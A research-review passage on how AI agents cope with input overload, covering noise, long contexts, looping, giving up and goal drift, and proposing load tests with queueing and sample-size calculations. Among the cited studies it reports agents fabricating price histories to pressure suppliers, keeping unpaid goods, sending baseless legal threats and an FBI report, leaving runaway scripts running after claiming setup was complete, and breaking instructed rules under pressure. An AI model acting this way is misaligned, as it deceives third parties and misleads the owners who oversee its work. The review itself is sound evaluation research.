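Agents also receive poor input when it arrives at an ordinary rate. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied records of people using agents and identified kinds of noise that were common and harmful. Users give ambiguous or contradictory instructions, include irrelevant details, change topic and ask questions that test the limits of what the agent knows. Tool calls fail or return incomplete outputs, wrong facts, misleading content or large amounts of useless text. The researchers then had a language model insert such noise into existing benchmarks. They tuned the model's instructions to harm the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while leaving every task solvable, so the noise is probably worse than what agents usually encounter.

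Across 24 models, noise cost on average about a fifth of the noise-free score. These are some of the success rates on τ²-bench, in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer:

| Model | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% |
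| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% |

A model's score without noise is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it will lose when noise is added. Qwen3-Max scored higher than GPT-5.2 at first, but lower once the tools became unreliable. Models that reason at length before answering usually lost a larger share of their noise-free score than models that don't. Wang and colleagues read the reasoning and found that these models often treated noise as an important clue and built an elaborate, wrong argument around it.

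The most useful finding for overload is that excess text and incomplete tool outputs had relatively mild effects, whereas failed calls did the most damage, pulling the average score down to 0.31. An agent can skip useless text, but a failed call leaves it without information it needs, such as the contents of an order. This is also the main reason to suspect that the tool failures in Gaia2's noise did more harm than the spam. But a short customer-service task adds much less excess text than an agent collects over a day of monitoring, and Wang and colleagues caution that their results may not hold where tools respond asynchronously.

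### Longer contexts

By mid-2025, many models could almost perfectly find a single sentence hidden in a very long document if the question used the same words as the sentence. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by the retrieval software company Chroma, showed that this was weak evidence that they could handle long inputs in general. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and kept the question fixed while changing the amount of text around the answer. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and answer had less wording and meaning in common. Models that could match such a pair in a short text failed to do so in a long one, so the question itself wasn't too hard.

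*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test here in which context builds up through an agent's own work. Four leading open models, GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, answered difficult questions by searching repeatedly and reading the results. Accuracy dropped sharply as the context grew, well before the context window was full. On two of the three benchmarks, no run ended because it ran out of context or allowed rounds. In the longest searches, most wrong answers came from agents that gave up or guessed.

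Hard questions also take longer to research, so some of this drop would appear even if length did no harm. Xia and colleagues partly address this by comparing two benchmarks. Searches on one were far longer than on the other yet succeeded more often, but giving up and guessing made up a larger share of its errors. The researchers left out closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose reasoning is usually encrypted, so their results don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 lose as much accuracy over a long search.

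### Why accuracy falls

One common explanation is that longer inputs spread the model's attention too thin. To produce each token, each of the model's many attention units gives every earlier token a weight. The weights in each unit add up to one, so in a longer text more tokens share the same total. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) applies this idea to counting objects in images and shows that, under simplified assumptions, each extra object changes the model's internal state less than the one before.

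Suppose an image has 100 patches, and a patch with an object gets ten times the weight of an empty one. A single object then receives 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%, of the attention. A second raises the objects' share to 17%. But going from 50 objects to 51 raises it only from 90.9% to 91.2%, so the model has very little to distinguish 50 from 51.

This could explain why agents fail to count alerts or emails exactly in large batches, but the evidence is indirect. The image model Qwen3-VL-8B was more often right about counts that were easier to tell apart in its internal state, but that correlation covers only ten counts, all in pictures. The idea also explains errors with many similar items better than errors from sheer volume. The padding that Chen and colleagues added didn't lower accuracy, which suggests that extra text alone doesn't dilute attention enough to matter.

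The evidence that similar but wrong material causes errors is stronger, because Chroma added such material deliberately and measured the effect. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the researchers inserted sentences about advice from a professor, or from a classmate in high school. One such distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with the length of the text. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Chroma wrote only four distractors for each of two questions, and some did much more harm than others. An agent that watches servers often faces similar distractors, since fifty alerts from one failure may differ only in a machine name or a time.

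The third explanation, accumulating errors, covers two processes. First, even if the model's judgement does not decline, independent slips make a fully correct batch less likely as the batch grows. This accounts for much of the collapse in fully correct batches. Second, errors can compound, because an early mistake stays in the context and leads to more. Wang and colleagues found that noise in the middle of a task usually did more damage than noise at the beginning or end. They suggest that by then the model is acting on what it has gathered and treats a false output as another fact. They also found that under tool noise the model's uncertainty about its next token stayed high from the middle of the task onwards. They acknowledge that this shows only that noise and instability occur together.

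Xia and colleagues provide stronger evidence of compounding by deleting parts of the context during a search. When they removed the agents' older reasoning and kept the search results, the agents searched for more rounds and in most cases ended up with longer contexts, but they gave up or guessed wrongly less often overall. Length alone can't explain this, so something in the old reasoning, perhaps the record of failed attempts, must have been doing harm. Removing everything except the last three rounds almost eliminated these failures, but it left many more searches unfinished because the agents lost track of what they had already found.

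## Looping, giving up and drifting off task

Looping, giving up and drifting off task do more damage than misjudging a single email because they can spoil all of the agent's later work. Some of the best-documented breakdowns happened to agents that received only a few events a day, so a breakdown after days of work does not prove that the agent had too much to deal with.

### Loops that start in the model

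A loop appears in a record of an agent's actions as the same command, message or line of reasoning, repeated with nothing new in between. Pipis, Garg and colleagues studied the simplest kind, in which a model repeats itself while reasoning about a single problem, in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). They gave nine open models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same passage of a sentence or two appeared in it at least 20 times.

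Looping depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, the smallest Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and the largest in 37%. The smallest OpenThinker model looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that supplied its training examples, looped in 4%. The smallest OpenThinker model also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest and 13% of its answers to the 20 easiest.

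Pipis and colleagues trace the loops to gaps in what a model has learned. Suppose a model has learned from examples to move forward 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. At a fork with five paths, it can't tell which one is right, so it splits the 70% evenly and gives each path 14%. Going back, at 30%, is now the most likely single move. A model that always picks the most likely move will go back every time, even though it rates moving forward as more than twice as likely overall. When the researchers trained a small model on a puzzle like this, it bounced between the start and the fork. In the contest problems, the equivalent of going back was restating a known fact.

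A model can also loop by repeating a mistake. In one contest problem, the small OpenThinker model repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. A loop gets harder to leave the longer it lasts, because the model becomes more likely to continue text that it has already repeated. In the puzzle, one looping example per thousand in the training data was enough to make the probability of going back approach 1 once a loop had begun.

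Raising the temperature stopped most of the loops but didn't fix their cause. At a temperature of one, the puzzle model needed 67 moves on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. An agent that keeps rerunning a failing command may be stuck in the same way, since the command is easy to repeat and the right repair is hard to find. This is an extrapolation from models that used no tools and are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we can infer little from the percentages about how often a current agent loops.

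### Loops in deployed agents and in their harnesses

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers probed six agents. The agents ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with email accounts and access to a chat server. Two of them seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down, but a user had in fact been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried four times to cause a real loop between two agents, Ash and Flux, which ran on the open model Kimi K2.5.

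The first attempt failed when Ash, asked to keep checking its files until nothing changed, stopped after about three minutes. In the second, a researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed wasted resources among the problems but left both scripts running. In the third, Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second Flux and posted its source code to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

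The fourth attempt produced the longest exchange. A researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question, and they kept doing so for at least nine days. In that time they used about 60,000 tokens, no more than six of the test logs in the coding example earlier in this report. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested. Because their instruction had no stopping point, the exchange is weak evidence that agents fall into loops by themselves. The background scripts are more worrying because the agent's own record looks finished while the scripts keep repeating outside the model.

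A loop can also be part of the harness. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote software that checks an agent project's code, without running it, for loops that are not guaranteed to end. They scanned 6,549 Python projects built with any of eight common agent toolkits. The software flagged 74 possible cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code.

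One of the 68 cases is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the harness adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. It sets no limit on retries, so the history keeps growing for as long as the model returns nothing. Retries like this were the most common type, with 17 cases. In another 16, the model could request tools indefinitely, and in 14, several agents could talk to each other with no limit on turns.

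The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned. The true share is higher, because the software couldn't analyse every kind of project and missed seven loops that the researchers found later. "Confirmed" means that the code would allow an endless loop, and the scan doesn't show how often one has happened. Nearly all the toolkits offer a limit on turns or retries, but a limit works only if it covers the whole cycle. A cap of ten turns on a subagent doesn't help if the surrounding code can keep restarting it forever.

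Hou and colleagues left out loops that come purely from a model's behaviour, so their count can't be compared with the rates for the mathematics problems. What started each round in a record shows whether the model or the surrounding code caused the loop. If the agent was free to do anything but chose the same failing command ten times, the model is at fault. If the harness sent the agent back because a reply didn't have the expected format, the code needs a limit on retries. A better model would trigger the second kind of loop less often but wouldn't remove it.

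### Giving up

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) contains the best-known records of agents abandoning their work. Agents ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. An agent had to find suppliers by web search, order goods by email and set prices, while a subagent restocked the machine and collected the cash. Each morning the agent received a notice of what had sold and whether there was new email. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The agent could see the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and keep notes on the rest.

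Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 in cash and stock on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but at least one of Sonnet's five runs sold nothing. Small misreadings usually caused the breakdowns. For example, a supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent told the subagent to restock the machine that morning. The goods came later in the day, so the subagent reported an error that the agent could have resolved by waiting a few hours.

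In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead wrote to an executive team that didn't exist and then announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. The harness answered every message without a tool call with a reminder to continue the mission. Sonnet replied that "the business is dead" and that no mission could continue. The record ends hundreds of messages later with an empty reply.

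Other models abandoned the task less dramatically after a similar misreading. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing the names of tools as ordinary text instead of calling them. It announced that it was moving on to the next day and received the standard reminder, and this exchange repeated for about 1,300 messages. Both the model and the harness caused the loop, since the reminder didn't include the fact that no tool call had arrived. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote to a supplier every day about goods that had already been delivered, shortening the notice in its threats of legal action from 30 days to one second.

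An agent can also resume its task after giving up. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that an email about a delivery was newer than its failed attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson measured when sales stopped for good, but not how many runs the agents abandoned. On average, sales stopped 82% of the way through a run for Sonnet, 44% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13% for Haiku. These figures include agents that kept working but ran the business badly. A drop in tool calls while work is still waiting is a more direct sign of disengagement, and most of the stronger models showed such a drop over time.

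Current models no longer fail in these ways. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor that lasts a full simulated year and adds deliveries that go wrong and suppliers who try to exploit the agent. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of $15,515 in the bank and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The developers' complaints have also changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5 making up price histories to use on suppliers and GPT-6 Sol keeping goods it hadn't paid for.

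Averages this high would be hard to reach if most runs collapsed in the first month, although a few runs could have collapsed. In *MerchantBench*, a 2026 simulation of an online shop with many more products and orders to follow, the best of eight models still ended the year with just 27% of the net assets that human participants achieved. Poor trading could explain that gap even if no agent gave up.

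### Drifting off task

Drift is the hardest of the three to see in a record, because each action makes sense given the one before it. In one of Sonnet's vending runs, sales were poor because the agent hadn't understood how to stock the machine. The agent attributed the poor sales to the location, so it looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and arranged meetings about other business models. Someone reading only the last twenty messages would see a diligent agent, and would notice the drift only by comparing those messages with the original instruction.

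Most experiments on drift give the agent a second goal that conflicts with the first. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had each agent manage an investment fund and told it either to minimize carbon emissions or to maximize profits. No stock served both goals. The agent then received news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invests in stocks that serve its assigned goal than it does without this pressure. If an agent invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2.

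When the instruction simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their one and only goal lowered the scores considerably. A harder test had the agent first pursue profit as a temporary means, then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. When agents went wrong, they more often failed to sell old stocks than bought new ones that conflicted with the goal. Checks for drift should therefore cover what an agent fails to do as well as what it does.

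*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from small fluctuations, these didn't drift in 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several carried on in the wrong direction, and Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved still further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of this test with the fund. Handing a long task from a cheap model to a better one partway through may therefore not correct drift that has already begun.

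The same researchers built a second simulation in which the agent orders the queue in an emergency room. One to four patients arrive at each step, and up to four leave. The agent was told to put insured patients first, but was under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models kept to the instruction, and nearly all recovered after taking over a bad run. This is the only drift experiment here in which work keeps arriving, but Menon and colleagues didn't vary the arrival rate, so it can't show how a flood of patients would affect drift.

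Coding agents drifted more readily. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve programming tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one version, the rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, and comments in the code argued that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task was breaking it in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 seldom broke that rule, although Haiku gave way when similar comments argued for privacy.

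"Drift" in these tests often means that a model broke its instructions in favor of security, privacy or the sickest patient, which some owners would welcome. It also looks different from losing track of a task. An agent that had lost track should break rules that protect these values as well as rules that conflict with them, but GPT-5 mini almost never broke a rule that protected security. The results look more like losing track in a version without hostile comments, where GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule about convenience more often as the tasks went on. A second model that read the agents' messages found no sign that they had planned to break it. None of these experiments measures how often an agent drifts during ordinary work, when nobody is arguing with its instructions.

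### Whether too much input is the cause

Backlund and Petersson tested one version of the overload explanation, that agents break down because their context fills up. If that is right, sales should stop at about the time the context becomes full, so they compared the date sales stopped with the date the context filled for nine models.

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until the context was full |
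|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.17, and the paper rightly concludes that growing input can't be the sole explanation. Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling long before their contexts were full, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context filled. But the low correlation depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and without that model it rises to about 0.8. Even the higher figure wouldn't prove that a full context causes breakdowns, because a model that uses more messages per simulated day will both fill its context and stop selling in fewer days.

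Two other tests point in opposite directions. GPT-4o mini did worse with a context of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, which suggests that accumulated volume does some harm. But reducing the pressure by removing the daily fee didn't help the same model, which seemed to get stuck waiting for one day after another. In every version of the simulation the agent had only a few events a day, so these runs can't show what a high arrival rate does.

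Of the three failures, disengagement has the best evidence linking it to load. The search agents that Xia and colleagues studied gave up or guessed more often as their contexts grew, although the content of their earlier reasoning mattered as well as its length. Some of Zeng and colleagues' agents also declared the work done too early when reports arrived one by one.

The evidence suggests that volume isn't the main cause of drift. Arike and colleagues replaced the long temporary phase with filler of the same length, a single token repeated thousands of times, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past actions with meaningless sentences. The more of these sentences there were, the worse the agent did afterwards. This suggests that an agent copies the pattern of its own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that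 explanation weren't statistically significant. Menon and colleagues also saw more drift after 32 steps of a temporary goal than after 16, but a longer phase contains more examples to copy as well as more text. The coding experiment has a similar problem, since agents that had done more tasks had also read more arguments against the rule.

Looping clearly increases with the difficulty of a problem, but Pipis and colleagues didn't vary the amount of input. Menon and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of extra events, in early trials they mention in an appendix. They sent the fund manager distracting requests from co-workers, which often led to long loops of replies but contributed little to drift. They therefore left the requests out of the main experiment, and they reported no counts. This is slight evidence that a flood of messages would make an agent loop before it made the agent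 drift from its goal.

None of these experiments raises only the event rate and also counts looping, giving up and drifting separately. An experiment that did both could use a setup like the vending business and plant the same recoverable setback in every run, such as a delivery that arrives a few hours late. Each run would be randomly assigned few other events, many other events, or few other events plus enough neutral filler to match the volume of text in the busy runs. People would then read the records without knowing which group each came from and count how many agents failed in each of the three ways.

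If only the busy group did worse, the events themselves would be the cause. If the filler group did just as badly, volume would be enough to explain it. If all three groups broke down at the same rate, the setback would be the cause and load would be irrelevant, at least at the levels tested. Such an experiment would need about 140 runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in breakdowns from 5% to 15%, whereas Backlund and Petersson had five per model.

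## Measuring how much input an agent can handle

### What carries over from operators

An agent and a control-room operator share much of the same problem. Both work at a limited speed and have to find a few important signals among many, often during a burst with a single cause.

Human operators and agents differ in ways that affect how to set a limit on input. Operators tire over a twelve-hour shift. An agent doesn't tire, but it may still do worse in the eighth hour than in the first because old text stays in its context. The owner can fix that by restarting the agent with an empty context, but the agent then loses whatever it had learned that day. The owner can also start a second copy when traffic rises, while a plant can't easily find a second trained operator in the middle of the night.

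Agents are also far easier to test than human operators. In Buddaraju's experiment, working operators each ran six one-hour scenarios on a simulator. An agent's owner can replay the same hour a thousand times, with the model, tools and traffic the agent will have in deployment.

Engineers can set an agent's limit by the same method, raising the load in steps, finding where performance drops and setting the limit below that point. The figure of ten alarms in ten minutes doesn't carry over, and no other single figure could replace it, because the time between an agent's actions varies too much. According to *Bistable by Construction* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents, that time ranges from seconds in a fast loop of tool calls to minutes when a person has to approve a step.

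### Whether better models will remove the limit

There is a serious case that the limit on how much input an agent can handle will soon disappear, which would make measuring it wasted effort. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long a person takes to do it, grew from 4 seconds in 2019 to more than 16 hours in 2026.

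The best evidence is about accumulated volume. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, such as repairing software. They capped the context at 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, a small part of either model's window, and the harness repeatedly replaced the history with a summary. Accuracy ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the whole history. On two of the sets, they also had the agents write a new summary after every action, and accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points.

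More copies of an agent could handle a high arrival rate of inputs. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. Training may also help. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes training agents under increasing time pressure in a simulation that keeps running while they think.

The optimists are probably already right about agents that watch a quiet inbox, but their case is weaker for busy agents. The tasks that Belcak and colleagues used waited for the agent, so they don't measure the effect of arrival rate. The researchers also describe a case where no short summary is enough, in which an agent records coin tosses and later needs the result of a particular one. Their remedy is to save the full history where the agent can search it, but this works only if the agent realizes that something is missing.

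Copies of an agent can also interfere with each other. *HiveMind* (2026) reports a test in which simulated coding agents shared one model service with a limit on requests. Five agents ran without trouble. With ten or more, between 72% and 100% failed, and a scheduler that made them take turns cut this to between 0 and 18%. The agents were simple scripts that quit at the first error they couldn't recover from, so fewer would fail with a better harness, but they would still have to wait for their share of the service.

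*AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a load test of real agents. It gave five agents the same computing tasks in two ways, one at a time and as a stream on a shared machine. When ten tasks arrived over 20 minutes, Claude Opus 5 scored only 1.8 percentage points lower than when given the tasks one at a time, a difference that could easily be chance. When 20 tasks arrived over an hour, some of them more demanding, it lost 13 points, and the other four agents lost between 16 and 23. More than half of Claude Opus 5's loss came from tasks that it hadn't finished at the time limit or finished only after the machine had exceeded its memory allowance. The machine therefore accounted for some of the loss, though the owner would still have gone without the work.

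A better model seems to raise the limit on how much input an agent can handle, and people then give it more to do. Scores on single tasks are a poor guide to that limit. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 scored almost the same when they did the ten tasks separately, at 74.9% and 74.3%. With the stream, GLM-5.3 scored 53.9% and Kimi-K3 scored 68.1%.

### Running a load test

The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have used most of its parts on agents or on the servers that run them, but separately.

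The test starts with a recording of real traffic from at least a normal week, plus the worst incident on file. The recording includes each event's text, arrival time and length, along with what people did about it. The test then replays this traffic to a copy of the agent whose tools act on a dummy system, so that the copy can't email real customers. Meta's *ARE* can schedule and replay events in this way.

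The software that sends the events must not wait for the agent to answer. *LLMRunner* (2026), a tool for testing model servers, can send requests at a fixed average rate or imitate a number of users who each wait for a reply, pause and then send again. With waiting users, the arrival rate is

N / (response time + pause),

where N is the number of users. Ten users who pause for 48 seconds send ten requests a minute if the server answers in 12 seconds. If it slows down to 60 seconds, they send only 5.6. The test has nearly halved its own load just when the server began to struggle. That is realistic for people in a chat, but a failing database doesn't wait for an answer before it sends the next alert.

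The next step is to plant events with a known correct response among the recorded ones. Before the first run, the tester writes down each response and its deadline, and a second person does the same without seeing the tester's answers. If they disagree about an event, the tester drops it. Maldaner and colleagues had to replace messages about a broken checkout page because an agent could reasonably mistake them for the payment failure it was supposed to report.

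Then vary arrival rate, item count and accumulated volume separately. A simple design uses the same 120 events throughout:

| What changes | Levels to try | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | 1, 2, 4 and 8 events a minute | The agent reads one event at a time and starts with an empty context |
| Item count | Groups of 1, 10, 40 and 120 | No new events arrive while the agent works on a group |
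| Accumulated volume | 0, 50,000, 200,000 and 500,000 tokens of old logs | One event a minute, read one at a time |

Tests at different message rates should use the same events, because a faster hour would otherwise also contain more text. Stanton and colleagues separated message rate from filtering for a similar reason. Filtering out unimportant messages also slows the stream, so an ordinary comparison can't show which change helped the operator. After the separate tests, another test should combine all the factors in the real harness, since their effects may reinforce each other.

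*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) shows that testing agents at a single setting can be misleading. It tested agents in games that continued while the agents reasoned, and varied difficulty and time pressure separately, with 32 runs for each setting. With plenty of time, an agent that planned at length scored 0.92, and one that combined planning with quick reactions scored 0.90. With little time, they scored 0.05 and 0.58, so a test at only the relaxed setting would have favored the agent that did far worse under time pressure.

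The replay also needs bursts, quiet periods and long stretches in which events arrive but none needs action. In *AOS-Bench*, GLM-5.3 scored 44.4% when 20 tasks arrived over an hour and 29.9% when they all arrived at once. It took on the work faster in the burst, but exceeded the memory allowance in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 2 when the tasks were spread out. Quiet periods show whether an agent stops watching or invents work for itself. Stretches of events that need no action show whether it responds to everything. Without them, an agent that did so would get a perfect score for missed events.

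Measuring capacity requires repeated runs at every setting, because an agent's results can vary widely on identical input. In a case study with 30 tasks, Zhu and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 three times on the same input, and it completed all 30, then 6, then all 30. In the bad run, it worked on one task at a time and left most of the others untouched. An owner who tested it only once would probably have seen a perfect run and missed this failure.

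### Scoring the runs

The first measure is the missed-event rate, with late responses counted as misses. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), about 79% of the answers that used extended reasoning were valid and on time when a model server ran 8 requests at once, but only 1.4% were when it ran 56. Almost none of the answers were invalid, so a score that ignored time would have shown no problem. Answers without extended reasoning always arrived in time, although their average delay rose from 2.6 to 14 seconds.

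Needless responses should be counted separately because unimportant events are so common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 events need a response, and an agent catches 48 of them but also responds to 5% of the other 950. About 48 of its responses are then needless, which is half the total. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) reports both detections and alerts for agents that watch intensive-care patients. The best agent detected 78.7% of the events that needed an intervention and issued 271 alerts, while a simpler one detected 41.0% and issued 876.

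When one fault sets off many alerts, a separate reply to each may be worse than one correct diagnosis. Chemical Processing describes tests in which researchers gave operators simulated alarm floods and asked them where the problem was, which alarms were important and what condition had caused them. The same questions would suit an agent facing forty alerts from one failed database.

The remaining measures are delay, cost and unfinished work. The delay measure should cover the slowest 5% of events as well as the average. The measure of unfinished work should include how many events are still waiting at the end and whether the queue was growing. *Inside the Trap* (2026), a study of servers for agents, counts a run as stable if fewer than 50 requests are waiting at the end and the queue has grown by no more than 10 in the last 25 minutes. For an agent that needs 12 seconds per event, 50 waiting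 events mean a ten-minute delay, so most owners would want a stricter rule.

### Calculating queues, context and cost

An agent that takes 12 seconds per event can handle five a minute. If ten a minute arrive for ten minutes, 50 are left waiting, and the last of them waits ten minutes.

The 12 seconds should be measured on the whole system, including the model. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes software that passes security alerts to a local model one at a time. It took 307 seconds to process eight alerts, or about 1.6 a minute. Without the model, the same queue handled 100 events in 14 seconds, or more than 400 a minute.

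Queues also form below the maximum rate, because events don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time s, queueing theory gives the average wait as

ρs / 2(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of time the agent is busy. With s at 12 seconds:

| Events per minute | Share of time busy | Average wait before the agent starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 6 seconds |
| 4 | 80% | 24 seconds |
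| 4.75 | 95% | 114 seconds |
| 5 | 100% | Keeps growing |

The last 5% of capacity is therefore nearly useless. Real alerts come in clusters, and some take much longer to handle than others, so actual waits will be longer than these.

Input accumulates in the context window even if the agent keeps up with it. Ten events a minute, at 300 tokens each, add 180,000 tokens in an hour, not counting anything the agent writes. At that rate, the 200,000-token window of Claude Opus 4.5 would fill in 67 minutes. The 1.05-million-token window of GPT-5.6 Sol would delay the problem, but it would still fill in just under six hours.

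Cost grows faster than volume because the model processes the whole context at every step. If the agent takes 300 steps in that hour and its context averages 90,000 tokens, it processes 27 million tokens. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text that Claude Fable 5.2 has recently processed and stored, so this costs about $5.40. In the second hour, the context averages 270,000 tokens and the same number of steps costs $16.20. If none of the text were stored, the first hour would cost $216 at the normal price of $8 per million tokens.

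### How many planted events are enough

An agent that misses nothing in a test may still miss events later. If it misses 5% of events, its chance of catching 59 independent events in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Zero misses in 59 trials therefore supports a missed-event rate below 5% at 95% confidence. With one miss, the same conclusion requires 93 trials, and with two it requires 124. Supporting a rate below 1% at the same confidence requires 299 trials without a miss.

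Good agents will often fail the 59-trial test. An agent with a true miss rate of only 2% has a 70% chance of missing at least one event in 59 trials. Planning for 124 or more trials and allowing a couple of misses is better than repeating the short test until the agent passes.

The trials also have to be independent. Planting 59 events in one run doesn't achieve this, because an agent that gets stuck after the third event will miss the other 56 for the same reason. The owner can instead use 59 separate runs and score one planted event from each, chosen in advance. Scoring whole runs also works, but 59 runs without a miss then support a claim about runs rather than events, that fewer than 5% of such runs contain a miss. The separate runs cost money but add little time, because copies of the agent can run side by side.

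Testing many settings also makes a lucky pass more likely. An agent that misses 5% of events at every load would still pass a 59-trial test about one time in twenty. Across ten settings, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. Any limit the results suggest should therefore be confirmed with new runs and new planted events.

### Choosing a limit and deciding when to test again

An agent's owner should decide what counts as a pass before looking at the results. They might require a missed-event rate below 5%, 95% of responses within five minutes, and a queue that isn't growing at the end of the test.

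If the agent passes at two, three and four events a minute and fails at five, four is the highest rate known to work, but performance can collapse at a slightly higher rate. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) describes a model server whose typical delay before the first token was 91 milliseconds with 200 users and 12 seconds with 500. The researchers tested nothing in between, so the jump could have come anywhere in that range. A limit of three events a minute leaves some room for traffic harder than the test. The size of the margin is a judgement, and it should be larger where a missed event does more harm.

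The limit also needs a figure for bursts. If each event takes 12 seconds and the deadline is five minutes, the agent can clear 25 simultaneous events in time. A safety margin of one fifth reduces that to 20. A usable limit might be three events a minute, no more than 20 at once, and a context below 100,000 tokens. The deadline and the kind of event should be stated with these figures, which depend on both.

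Any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the harness is a reason to test again. For example, Yakushev and colleagues had an agent watch a live stream of system logs for problems such as memory leaks. The agent reasoned at length about unrelated issues, fell behind the stream and got less than 10% of its 34 tasks right. After the researchers added one paragraph telling it to consider only resource problems and keep its reasoning short, the versions they tried with the same model got between 26% and 62% right.

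Traffic changes too. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes software that detects when a stream of security alerts no longer resembles earlier data, then triggers retraining of the model that sorts them. The same signal could trigger a new load test. Simpler triggers would be a ten-minute period busier than any in the test, or a rise of a quarter in average handling time. Handling time can rise even when the owner changes nothing, if the company that hosts the model is handling heavy demand.

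### Tests that give the wrong answer

An average can hide bursts, as it can in a plant's monthly report, so owners should score bursts separately. If an agent takes 12 seconds per event, 60 events in an hour keep it busy for only a fifth of the time. But if 40 of them arrive within five minutes, the agent handles 25 in that time and leaves 15 waiting. Similarly, an agent that misses every important event in a burst can still have a 95% success rate for the week if the burst contains only one in twenty of the week's important events.

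Planted events can be too easy to detect. A message headed "URGENT: database down" stands out, while the first sign of a real failure may be a routine-looking notice with one unusual number in it. One check is to search the traffic for words such as "urgent" and "failed". If the search finds nearly all the planted events, the test measures little more than the ability to spot keywords. Past incidents that people noticed late are a better source of test events.

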